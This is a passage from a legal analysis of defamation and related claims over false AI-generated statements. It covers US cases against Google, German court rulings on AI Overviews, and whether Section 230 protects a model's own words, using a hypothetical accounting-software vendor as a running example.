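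A company can know something only through its people, so Starbuck will have to show that the individuals responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. Neither side gave the court copies of the 2025 letters. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods, and that the responsible employees might have read them and done nothing although they could have fixed the problem. If so, their inaction would be evidence of actual malice. Google objected that its lawyers do not run its AI, but Adams was not convinced at this stage that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the output.

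Each of these steps is only a possibility, but Delaware law requires no more than that at the start of a case. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer describe the state's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Adams even refused to rule out Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him, which rests on another supposed admission by the AI. Adams did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed that it can for this motion only. At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence, and his lawyer conceded that finding the two unnamed people could be a problem.

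Surviving dismissal means somewhat more in Keene's case, because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not just conceivable. Keene, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, was in prison for a drug offence when he agreed to help the FBI by befriending a suspected serial killer. In May 2025, Google's AI Overviews apparently confused the two men. Bot Mutiny reports Keene's allegation that the overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained to Google twice that month and again after June 27, and he alleges that the company apologised privately for an unknown error.

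Like Starbuck, Keene has to prove actual malice, because he is a limited public figure. His amended complaint, filed on October 14, 2026, adds statements from June to September of that year. According to the filing, an AI Overview on June 15 again described him as serving a life sentence. That is very close to what he had reported a year earlier, so it is good evidence that Google knew of the problem and had not fixed it. His earlier complaints help less with another Overview, from July, which allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer". Keene denies ever selling guns, but his first complaints were about a murder conviction, and it is hard to see how Google could have learned from them that a claim about guns was false.

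A vendor would face the same difficulty. If it complains that a model's output included a made-up fine for a data leak, the complaint is strong evidence against the developer when the fine reappears, but much weaker evidence when the next false claim is about a bankruptcy.

### Wolf River Electric's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric has a stronger case than the three men because customers told the company that they had believed the false statement and cancelled their contracts. Justin Nielsen and three friends founded the company in 2014. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* describes it as Minnesota's largest solar contractor.

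In September 2024, employees of the solar company Wolf River Electric found a Google AI Overview stating that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. In its complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), Wolf River goes through the four web pages that Google cited. None reported that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and two never mentioned the company. One of those two was the attorney general's announcement of a 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies.

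The AI Overview seems to have attributed those companies' legal trouble to Wolf River, a firm in the same business. The details changed with the wording of the search. One version dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024, when the attorney general actually sued four solar lenders. A third implied that Wolf River was part of settlements that returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

Google's search box made the problem worse by suggesting phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. Some versions also included instructions for filing a complaint with the attorney general, and Wolf River says several customers filed one. A Reddit user repeated the claim as fact, and someone who had just interviewed for a job there replied that these were "major red flags". The company also alleges that competitors used the claim against it.

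PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancellations in late 2024. The complaint lists losses from March 2025, just before the company sued.

| March 2025 | What the customer did | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | Cancelled a home-sized solar system, mentioning lawsuits found on Google | $39,680 |
| 4th | Turned down a proposal because of the supposed state lawsuit | $26,400 |
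| 5th | Cancelled a system of 104 panels | $150,000 |
| 11th | A non-profit cancelled a solar project and a lighting project | $174,044 |

The $150,000 customer cancelled even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the statements were false. Nielsen told a reporter that after such a red flag "it's damn near impossible to win them back". His experience suggests that a vendor's correction does not undo the harm, even when the vendor knows whom to contact.

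In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private company with real losses. The disclaimer is also less of an obstacle than in *Walters*. According to the complaint, the words "Generative AI is experimental" appeared only after the reader clicked "Show more", and the rest of the notice advised people to consult a professional for legal advice. Someone choosing a solar installer would probably not have taken the notice as a warning that the lawsuit might not exist.

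Walters's negligence claim failed on the question of what a careful developer would have done, which Wolf River can also answer. A simple program could have checked whether each page that Google cited contained the words "Wolf River". It would have flagged two of the four sources for the most damaging sentence. This wouldn't prove that the sentence was false, but it would be a good reason to check further before publishing it. Google could reply that such a filter would also block many correct summaries, for example where a page uses a company's legal name instead of its trading name. Experts could test how often that happens.

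Minnesota law may still require more than negligence. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), the state's supreme court held that a company suing a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest. A state lawsuit over consumer fraud is surely such a matter, so the case could depend on whether Google counts as a media defendant when its software writes a summary. The complaint asserts malice but doesn't describe any request to Google for a correction before Wolf River sued, so the company would need other evidence of malice for that period. Malice would be easier to prove for any false statements Google published after receiving the complaint.

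### From $390,000 to $210 million

The cancelled and refused projects in the complaint were priced at about $390,000 in total. Wolf River's loss was smaller because the company no longer had to buy the panels or pay people to install them. If a quarter of the price would have been profit, the loss was about $98,000.

Wolf River's own estimates are far higher. In a letter that accompanied the complaint on March 14, 2025, it put its loss for 2024 at $24.7 million. On June 3, it told Google that its damages were roughly $110 million to $210 million.

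The listed cancellations all happened in 2025, so none can count towards the 2024 figure. At their average price of $78,000, it would take more than 300 lost projects to make up $24.7 million even in revenue. Google introduced AI Overviews to the general American public in May 2024, so Wolf River would have had to lose those projects in less than eight months. That isn't impossible for the largest installer in the state, because most people who read the false statement would never have called. But the company will have to separate the statement's effect from other influences on solar sales, including interest rates and genuine customer complaints. The non-profit that cancelled on March 11 did give a reason the company could quote.

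The company also claims presumed damages, which would reduce what it has to prove about its losses. But the supposed lawsuit is probably a matter of public concern, and if it is, the company must prove actual malice to get presumed damages under *Gertz*.

The $24.7 million letter also led a federal judge to send the case back to Minnesota state court. Google could move the case to federal court because the two companies are based in different states and more than $75,000 was at stake, but it had to do so within 30 days of learning that the case qualified. It waited until June 9, arguing that the complaint itself had not made this clear. In January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had learned everything it needed to know from the letter in March. Volokh notes that large companies are thought to prefer federal courts, partly because they fear that local juries favour local businesses.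 Bryan did not rule on whether Google had defamed anyone, and no court appears to have done so since.

### No damages so far

Volokh counted nine American libel suits over AI output as of June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The Wall Street Journal noted in October 2025 that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to TechYes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*, and none appears to have done so since.

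Starbuck sued Meta after its AI falsely placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled about four months later, in August 2025, and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot. The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?* describes the terms as undisclosed. A small vendor, such as an accounting software company, can't expect the same treatment, because it lacks Starbuck's large following and couldn't embarrass Meta as he could.

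The two newest suits in Volokh's count involve exaggeration. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered crypto tokens. A court found that he had broken the registration rules but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he settled without admitting anything. Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and X's chatbot Grok generated statements that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception, and that the statements continued after he complained. Volokh thinks Grok's statements were right about the SEC's view but apparently wrong about the court's.

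This kind of mistake can harm any business that has faced an accusation, and it is harder to sue over than a complete fabrication. Under American law, a statement is not defamatory if it is substantially true, so the developer can argue that an accurate summary would have left readers with much the same opinion of Grybniak. Wolf River doesn't face this problem, because the attorney general never sued it.

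Canadian law is much more favourable to claimants than American law. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI Overview falsely described him as a sex offender. His claim against Google fell under the Canadian rules, which the Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009). A claimant has to prove only that the words would lower his reputation, that they referred to him and that the defendant communicated them to someone else. The law then presumes that the words were false and harmful, and unlike the American rules, it does not require the claimant to prove fault, even carelessness.

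In Canada, a defendant can escape liability by proving that the statement was true or that it reported responsibly on a matter of public interest. The second defence depends largely on how diligently the defendant tried to verify the allegation, so a developer whose software published an accusation without any check would have trouble establishing it. Canadian law therefore ordinarily starts close to the strict liability that the Georgia court refused to impose on OpenAI.

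### The accounting vendor's three statements

Only one of the three false statements about the accounting vendor is clearly defamatory.

| | A: a feature the software lacks | B: a fine for a data leak | C: a defect in bank imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damages the vendor's reputation | No, it is flattering | Yes | Only if it implies misconduct |
| Reached someone else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
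| Fault | Irrelevant | Probably negligence | Probably negligence if defamatory |
| Loss the vendor might recover | Nothing | $30,000 | Up to $5,000 if defamatory |

Statement A costs the vendor money, but it makes the company look better than it is. Some buyers may later blame the vendor because the product disappointed them by lacking the payroll feature, but the model never wrote that the vendor had lied. The vendor would have a better argument for defamation if the model had written that it advertises payroll filing but doesn't deliver it.

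With statement C, a few extra words can change what the vendor has to prove. If the model writes only that bank imports corrupt records, the vendor has to sue for injurious falsehood and prove that the developer knew the claim was false or was reckless. If the model adds that the vendor concealed the defect, proving negligence is probably enough. The vendor loses the same 100 buyers and $5,000 either way.

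Statement B fits defamation best. It accuses the vendor of mishandling its customers' data so badly that a regulator punished it, and accusations like that make people avoid a company. The vendor is probably a private figure. To show negligence, it could argue that regulators usually announce their fines, so the developer could have had its model look for an announcement before naming the company. If the court treats the leak as a private matter, as in *Greenmoss*, a jury might also award presumed or punitive damages. Otherwise, unless the vendor proves actual malice, it can recover only for the harm it can prove.

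The accounting vendor can prove the $30,000 loss only if the lost customer cooperates. Wolf River's customers mentioned the supposed lawsuit when they cancelled, and one worried customer sent a screenshot. But a prospect has no reason to explain its decision, so the vendor may never find out that a model invented the fine. If it does, it would still have to pay lawyers to pursue a claim that, without presumed or punitive damages, is worth about $30,000.

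## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German company can ask a court to stop a false statement about it without proving that anyone was careless or that it lost a sale. A lawsuit can therefore be worthwhile even for a vendor that doesn't know which customers it lost.

Two Munich publishers from the same group sued Google in early 2026. One sells books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's search box suggested "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", to people who typed the shop's name. On January 20, the AI Overview for that search began with "yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. A second version, on January 26, also began with "yes".

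The Overviews accused the publishers of luring customers into subscription traps, frequently changing their names and demanding money from people who had already paid. They also advised readers how to respond. Google's AI had apparently mixed the publishers up with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning didn't mention the publishers. Wolf River Electric found the same kind of citation for the invented lawsuit against it.

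On February 2, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal warning demanding that it sign a promise to stop, backed by a penalty for any breach. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar answer. Google asked for more information on February 24. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

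### Why the summary counted as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between people who directly cause a wrongful interference and people who only contribute to it. A court can order either to stop, even if they were not at fault. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held in 2018 that search engine operators generally belong to the second group. They can't check the whole web, so they have to act only when someone alerts them to an obvious violation. Google argued that AI Overviews deserved the same treatment, and that neither the warning nor the form had shown an obvious violation.

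The Munich court ruled that Google was directly responsible for the answer. Google's AI had written it in its own words and structure, with an introduction, a list of the supposed scam's features and some advice. The AI had also made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection between the publishers and the other companies. The court attributed the answer to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

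The court then decided that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to AI Overviews, because Google can at least compare its own summary with the pages it is based on. People also need search engines to find anything on the web, but they can manage without an AI Overview. Google suggested at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

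Limiting Google's duty to obvious violations would also have left the publishers without a remedy for less obvious ones. They couldn't sue the law firm, because it had never written anything about them.

Google's other defence was that readers could see the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that readers could check the sources and might know they should. But it compared an AI Overview to a newspaper's front page. Publishers can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The Overview likewise gave a complete answer, with no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to open every link before believing it.

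This is nearly the opposite of the Georgia court's view in *Walters*, where OpenAI's warnings helped to defeat the claim, and it goes further than the Delaware court in *Starbuck*, which left the question for later. The facts also differ, since the journalist in *Walters* never believed the answer and the Munich court found no warning in the Overview's text. A prominent notice beside a particular claim might have changed the result, but a general notice probably wouldn't have, because the court reasoned that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it.

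The judgment leaves open whether Google has any duty before someone complains. The court wrote that it might be possible to require a check only after notice, but it didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this part of the judgment may matter more to search engines than the question of whose statement the answer is. After a complaint, Google would have to compare the answer with its sources even if the error was not obvious.

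The EU's Digital Services Act didn't help Google either. It protects companies that store other people's content until they learn that it is illegal, but the court held that the Overview was Google's own content. EU law also gave the publishers no claim. The General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, but it does not protect companies. The AI Act only provides for complaints to a regulator.

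### What Google had to stop, and what it had to pay

On May 28, the court barred Google from repeating most of the accusations in AI Overviews like the two in the case. Google had argued that no order was needed because the text had already changed. The court replied that the algorithms might produce the same claims again and that Google had not signed the promise the publishers had asked for.

Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. If the court can't collect a fine, it can detain members of Google's management. The fines go to the state, not to the publishers. Under German law, a court can fine a company only if the company was at fault for the breach. Google could therefore try to show that it had taken every reasonable step and that its AI had still repeated the accusation in a new form.

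The publishers didn't win everything. The court refused to prohibit the AI's statement that they worked with a particular debt collector, because doing so is not especially damaging to a company's reputation and the publishers hadn't shown that the statement was false. For the more damaging factual claims, Google had to show that they were true, and anonymous complaints on review sites weren't enough. The court also rejected a request to ban an accusation that appeared in neither Overview.

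Google must pay 80% of the court costs and 80% of the publishers' legal costs. The publishers must pay the other 20% of the court costs and 20% of Google's legal costs. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers whatever the result, which makes small claims much less attractive. American courts have also traditionally been reluctant to prohibit a defamatory statement before trial, because of the First Amendment. The Munich court gave freedom of expression less weight than usual, reasoning that an algorithm's output reflects Google's business activity more than anyone's convictions.

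But the publishers asked only for an injunction, so the court awarded them nothing for any lost sales. Suppose the accounting vendor were German and won a similar order against statement C, the invented defect in bank imports, after the statement had already turned away 80 of the 100 buyers. The order might save the last 20 sales, worth $1,000 in profit. To recover the $4,000 already lost, the vendor would have to claim damages and prove fault.

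### Damages for false facts about a business

Section 823, the general tort provision of the German Civil Code, requires people to pay for harm they intentionally or negligently cause to someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right". Purely financial loss is not on the list, so the German starting point is much like the American economic loss rule. The courts have softened it by recognising an established business as an "other right", but the defendant's conduct must be directed at the business itself. In 1958, the Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate a factory that had stood idle after an excavator cut its electricity cable, because the accident could have affected any customer on that cable.

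A false sentence about the accounting vendor's software is different, since it concerns that one business. But this right only fills gaps left by more specific rules, and section 824 is one of those rules. It covers false statements of fact that could endanger someone's credit or otherwise harm their livelihood. The speaker has to pay for the resulting loss if they knew, or should have known, that the statement was false. A careless mistake can therefore be enough, whereas American injurious falsehood requires knowledge or recklessness.

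Statement C fits section 824 well because it is a false factual claim about the vendor's product and drives customers away. Unlike in a US defamation case, the vendor wouldn't have to show that the model had accused it of dishonesty. Proving the amount of the loss would also be easier. Under German law, lost profit is the profit the business could probably have expected in the ordinary course of events, and judges may estimate the sum. They would still need some evidence, such as a drop in sales while the false answer was appearing.

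The vendor would still have to show that the developer should have known about the error. If the model had searched the web, the vendor could cite the Munich court's observation that a developer can compare an answer with its sources. Publishing a false claim that no cited page supports would look careless. That argument is weaker if the model answered from memory, because there are no cited pages to check the answer against. The Munich judges didn't decide whether Google had been negligent, because an injunction doesn't require negligence.

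Section 824 also exempts a speaker from damages if the speaker doesn't know that a statement is false and either the speaker or the recipient has a legitimate interest in it. Someone choosing accounting software, for example, has a legitimate interest in whether it corrupts records. German courts generally expect a speaker who relies on this exception to have taken reasonable care over the facts, so it shouldn't excuse a developer that never checks anything. But if courts applied it generously to chatbots, a vendor would recover little for the period before it complained, much as in the United States. Once the vendor has sent convincing evidence, the developer can hardly claim that it didn't know.

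Statement A, the invented payroll feature, is harder to fit under section 824. The section's wording doesn't require a negative statement, and handling tickets and refunds costs the vendor $3,000 a month. But the Federal Court of Justice says section 824 is meant to protect a business's economic reputation, and this statement makes the software look better than it is. A court could also reduce the damages by any profit the vendor made from customers who came for the payroll feature and stayed without it. If section 824 didn't apply, the vendor could try the right to an established business, but I don't expect a court to extend that right to a favorable statement. An injunction is doubtful for the same reason.

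The results for an ordinary answer from a subscription chatbot compare as follows.

| | German injunction | German damages | US damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a feature the software lacks | Doubtful | Up to $3,000 a month if section 824 applies and the developer was careless | Up to $3,000 a month, but only after notice |
| C: a defect in bank imports | Likely | Up to $5,000 if the developer was careless and the exception doesn't apply | Only sales lost after notice |

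An American vendor that complained after six months could claim at most $6,000 of the $24,000 that statement A costs over eight months. A German vendor could in principle claim the full amount, but it would have to win on every uncertain point.

Germany's unfair competition statute would be stricter still, because it prohibits damaging factual claims about a competitor's goods unless the speaker can prove them true. It would apply to statement C if the developer also sold accounting software, but most AI developers don't compete with the vendors their models describe.

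### Google's appeal and the other rulings

Google announced in June that it would appeal. In a statement, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" rather than how AI Overviews work in general (quoted in So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

This argument has some merit. An appeal court could hold Google directly responsible only for claims that go beyond the linked pages, and treat a faithful summary like a search result. Such a ruling would still help most vendors whose products a model misdescribes by mistake, but not a vendor whose competitor had planted a false review that the AI repeated. The Munich court went further and also held Google responsible for complaints that might have come from review sites, because the AI had put them in its own words.

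Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chat-like search feature, listed cheap imitations of its scents and linked to their sellers. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise the imitations. The court held that Google neither controlled the content of the answers nor presented them as its own advertising, and that it only provided the technical means of displaying other people's content.

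The two courts disagree about how much control Google has over what its AI writes. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could make search companies remove too much. But the Berlin case was about trademark use, which has its own legal test, and the company didn't complain that Google's AI had invented facts about it. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) notes that the AI's answers largely matched the ordinary search results and linked to a source for each statement. The Berlin ruling would therefore be of limited help to a developer whose model had made up a product defect.

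In September 2025, a court in Frankfurt also ruled for Google. A doctors' association had complained under competition law about an AI Overview on a type of surgery. The court found that the Overview was not wrong when read as a whole, but accepted that a false one could in principle be an abuse of Google's market power.

Other German courts have also held companies responsible for what their software writes. In 2024, a court in Kiel ruled against a business information website whose automated system had wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The website's operator argued that no human had been involved, but the court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to use the software. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from claiming that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

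The most recent order involves a doctor whom Google's AI Mode confused with another former professor, attributing that man's criminal conviction to him (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The doctor wrote to Google on August 28, 2026, the day he found out, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter on September 15 didn't help either. On September 24, less than four weeks after the doctor first wrote, a court in Aachen prohibited the statements, relying on the Munich judgment. His sworn statement was enough to support his account.

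The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have checked the complaint by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI, which would have identified the mistake. I'm less confident in this test. Language models often change their answers when someone contradicts them, so a company could use the same method to remove an accurate report about its own misconduct. Asking the AI to compare its answer with the cited pages, as the Munich court suggested, would be more reliable.

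All of these rulings come from regional courts and don't bind other German courts. No decision on Google's appeal in the Munich case appears to have been published. The appeal goes to Munich's Higher Regional Court and would end there, because the Federal Court of Justice doesn't hear appeals over interim injunctions. The Federal Court of Justice can settle the question only if someone brings ordinary proceedings, perhaps by suing for the lost sales.

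## Whether Section 230 protects a model's own words

The Munich court treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement. In the United States, a developer might try to avoid that result by invoking Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from lawsuits over what other people post. Under its main provision, no service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider" (U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*).

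Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. If a model's developer is partly responsible for creating a false product description, it is a content provider too, and it can't claim that the description is only someone else's content.

Congress wrote Section 230 with message boards in mind. The Ninth Circuit recounts in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that courts had held services that removed some offensive posts liable for the ones they missed, which gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 therefore protects a service's decisions to publish, edit or remove other people's posts.

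Section 230's protection normally continues after someone complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service doesn't become liable for leaving a false post up after the victim reports it. Whether Section 230 applies matters a great deal to the accounting vendor, because notice makes most of its other claims much stronger. If Section 230 does apply, the vendor could send the developer conclusive evidence that statement C, the invented defect in bank imports, is false and still have no claim against the developer.

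A broken promise to remove something is treated differently. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue over Yahoo's alleged promise to take down fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted.

Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property claims, but the Ninth Circuit held in an earlier appeal in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* that ordinary false advertising claims don't fall under it.

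### Contributing to what makes the content illegal

The leading case on who counts as a creator is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and housing groups sued it for discrimination. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the required questions or the profiles built from the answers, but did protect the "Additional Comments" box. In *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, Villanueva (2026) explains that the box's prompt was generic and didn't encourage anyone to write something illegal.

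Under the court's test, a service helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting a post's spelling or trimming its length doesn't count. But in Judge Alex Kozinski's example, an editor who removes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal an artwork is responsible for the libel. A misdescription is unlawful mainly because it is false, so the test largely depends on who introduced the falsehood.

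The housing groups overcame the Section 230 defense but lost the case four years later, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws did not apply to people choosing a roommate.

### Search snippets, map pins and star ratings

Developers' best precedents come from lawsuits over search engines. Colin O'Kroley searched Google for his own name and found a snippet in which the words "indecency with a child" appeared just before the name of a lawsuit he had brought. He had never faced such a charge. The snippet quoted a page that listed several court cases, and the one before his involved child indecency. He sued Google. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from someone else's page and Google had only excerpted them automatically.

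*Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019) is closer to the vendor's position because the claimants were businesses that said they had lost customers. Fourteen locksmith companies sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo over map results full of scam locksmiths who pretended to be local. Some scammers supplied a false address. Others gave only vague information, such as an area code, which the search engines turned into a map pin at a specific spot. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that Section 230 protected the search engines in both situations because they had used neutral methods to display the scammers' information.

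The Ninth Circuit has also protected the star ratings that Yelp calculates from its users' reviews. An average is a kind of summary, so the ruling is a useful precedent for a developer whose model condenses fifty reviews into a sentence.

A New Jersey federal court extended Section 230's protection to search suggestions in *Obado v. Magedson*, reasoning that suggestions show only that other people have connected a name with certain words. Wolf River Electric would therefore have more trouble suing over Google's suggestion "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" than over the AI Overview that invented the lawsuit. It could argue that people searched for those words because they had read the Overview, but would have to prove that.

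### The argument from prompts and training text

Jess Miers, then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the best-known case for protecting chatbots in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that ChatGPT writes nothing until a user prompts it, and that its answers consist entirely of information other people had put on the web, like a more elaborate Google snippet. When a commenter questioned the claim about where the information comes from, Miers agreed that it wasn't her strongest argument and relied more on the user's prompt.

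The prompt argument works well when a competitor asks a chatbot to write a fake review claiming that the accounting software corrupts records, because the competitor supplied the false claim and the chatbot put it into prose. It works badly when a user asks which accounting programs file payroll taxes and gets a false answer, because nothing false came from the user.

Supporters of immunity can also argue that the statute covers companies whose models summarize content, because the services it protects include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". But this definition only identifies who may use the defence. *Roommates* established that the same company can be a protected service for some of the content on its site and the creator of the rest.

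The practical argument for immunity is stronger. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, concluded in Lawfare in 2023 that Section 230 probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, but he worried that developers facing expensive lawsuits in fifty states would restrict what their models can do, and that start-ups would find the costs harder to bear than Google would. Kozinski had a similar concern in *Roommates*, where he wrote that close cases should be decided in favour of immunity so that websites don't suffer "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

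Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her position. She told Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that chatbots express their developers' editorial framing, which makes the developers "at least partial 'creators'" of the answers. She would like a new immunity designed for generative AI, and finds liability hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. Such an immunity might protect a developer from the competitor with the fake review, but it wouldn't obviously cover a mistaken answer to an honest question.

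### Why the statute's authors disagree

Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, both think it doesn't protect generative AI, according to Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. Cox argues that a service that helped create the content can't use the defence, and that ChatGPT creates content. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it, but this is still the most natural reading of the statute's phrase "in whole or in part".

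Justice Neil Gorsuch took a similar view during the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes his remark that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Those four verbs come from the statute. Remarks at oral argument have no legal force, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

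Eugene Volokh points out that someone libelled in a Facebook post can't sue Facebook but can sue the person who wrote the post. A hallucination has no separate author to sue, so immunity for the developer would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone", as Brown quotes him. The Munich judges were worried about the same problem.

Another problem with the argument from training text is that it would apply equally to human writers, who learn their words and most of their facts from other people. Yet a journalist can't escape a libel suit by showing that every word in the article had appeared in print before.

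Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, may agree that Section 230 doesn't apply to generative AI. In *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*, Marcus transcribes a Senate hearing at which a senator reminded Altman that he had accepted this on a podcast.

### Four answers about the accounting software

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because it depends on where the falsehood came from. Suppose a chatbot gives four different answers about the accounting vendor:

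| What the model does | Who introduced the falsehood | For broad immunity | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies an outdated feature list that still includes payroll filing | The vendor | Protected | Protected |
| Accurately summarises a false review about bank imports | The reviewer | Protected | Not protected, because the wording is the model's |
| Combines reports about two firms and gives the vendor another firm's fine | The model, from accurate pages | Protected, like O'Kroley's snippet | Not protected |
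| Invents a fine with no source | The model | Protected, because of the prompt and training text | Not protected |

The copied feature list is an easy case because the model has reproduced someone else's information, as a search result does, and the vendor can correct its own page.

The accurate summary of a false review is the hardest of the four cases. Under *Roommates*, the developer has a good argument that it contributed nothing to the illegality, since the review was already false. The Yelp ruling also helps the developer. But the statute covers "creation" as well as "development", and the model has created a new sentence. A blogger who read the review and wrote in her own words that the software corrupts records would be responsible for that sentence. Section 230 would protect her if she had only reposted the review.

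The exact wording could decide the case. "One reviewer reports that bank imports corrupted his records" is a fair account of the review. "Bank imports corrupt records" presents one person's complaint as an established fact, with certainty the model added. A court could reasonably protect the first sentence and not the second. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns platforms that a summary of user reviews may count as new content, and advises them to keep records showing how each answer derives from what users wrote.

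When a model confuses two firms and says the wrong one was fined, the vendor it misdescribes should usually defeat a Section 230 defense. The other firm did pay a fine, and the page reporting it was accurate. Only the model attributed the fine to the vendor, and that claim appears on no page. The snippet in O'Kroley also gave a false impression, by putting two cases side by side, but its words appeared in that order on the original page.

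The map pins in *Marshall's Locksmith* are a better comparison for developers, because an algorithm placed some of them at locations nobody had specified. But the deception there began with scammers who pretended to be local, whereas in the vendor's case nobody was deceptive before the model wrote its answer.

In a comparable case, the Fourth Circuit ruled that Section 230 didn't bar claims against Public Data, a website that sold background checks, over inaccuracies the site had allegedly introduced when it processed public records (Villanueva). *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes another case, in which a court treated the data broker LiveRamp as the content provider of the dossiers it compiled, although the Data Marketplace where it sold them also included other people's content. A product profile that a model assembles from twenty web pages seems similar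 to those dossiers.

It is hard to see how a fine that a model invented could be information "provided by another". Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, found that an early version of ChatGPT falsely said he had been found liable for stealing trade secrets. No third party had accused him of anything, and the association presumably came from his academic articles about trade secrets.

### How design changes the answer

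*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argues that whether Section 230 protects a model's output depends on how the system works. An extractive system answers only with passages copied from its sources. An abstractive system, such as ChatGPT, writes its own text. An extractive system has a much stronger claim to protection because someone else wrote every sentence it produces, although it could still mislead by joining two quotations.

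Henderson and colleagues describe how developers pay contractors to write ideal answers, then train the model to imitate them. Some of the text that shapes a chatbot therefore doesn't come from third parties, which weakens the argument that a chatbot only repackages the web. But it would be difficult to trace a false claim about one vendor to those contractors, and a court may not want to try.

These distinctions could reward the less accurate design. One shopping assistant might only quote web pages and repeat 50 false claims in 1,000 answers about small vendors. Another might compare each claim with the vendor's help pages, write its own conclusion and make 10 mistakes in as many answers. If Section 230 protects quotations but not new text, vendors could sue the second developer over its 10 mistakes but couldn't sue the first over any of its 50. The first developer would also have no legal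 reason to act on complaints.

The quoting assistant has some advantages that this count omits, since its readers can see who made each claim and the vendor has somebody to sue. But an anonymous reviewer is usually hard to find and unable to pay, and the customers the vendor loses probably won't check who wrote the passage. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want courts to consider which technical choices their rulings will encourage.

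### What courts have decided so far

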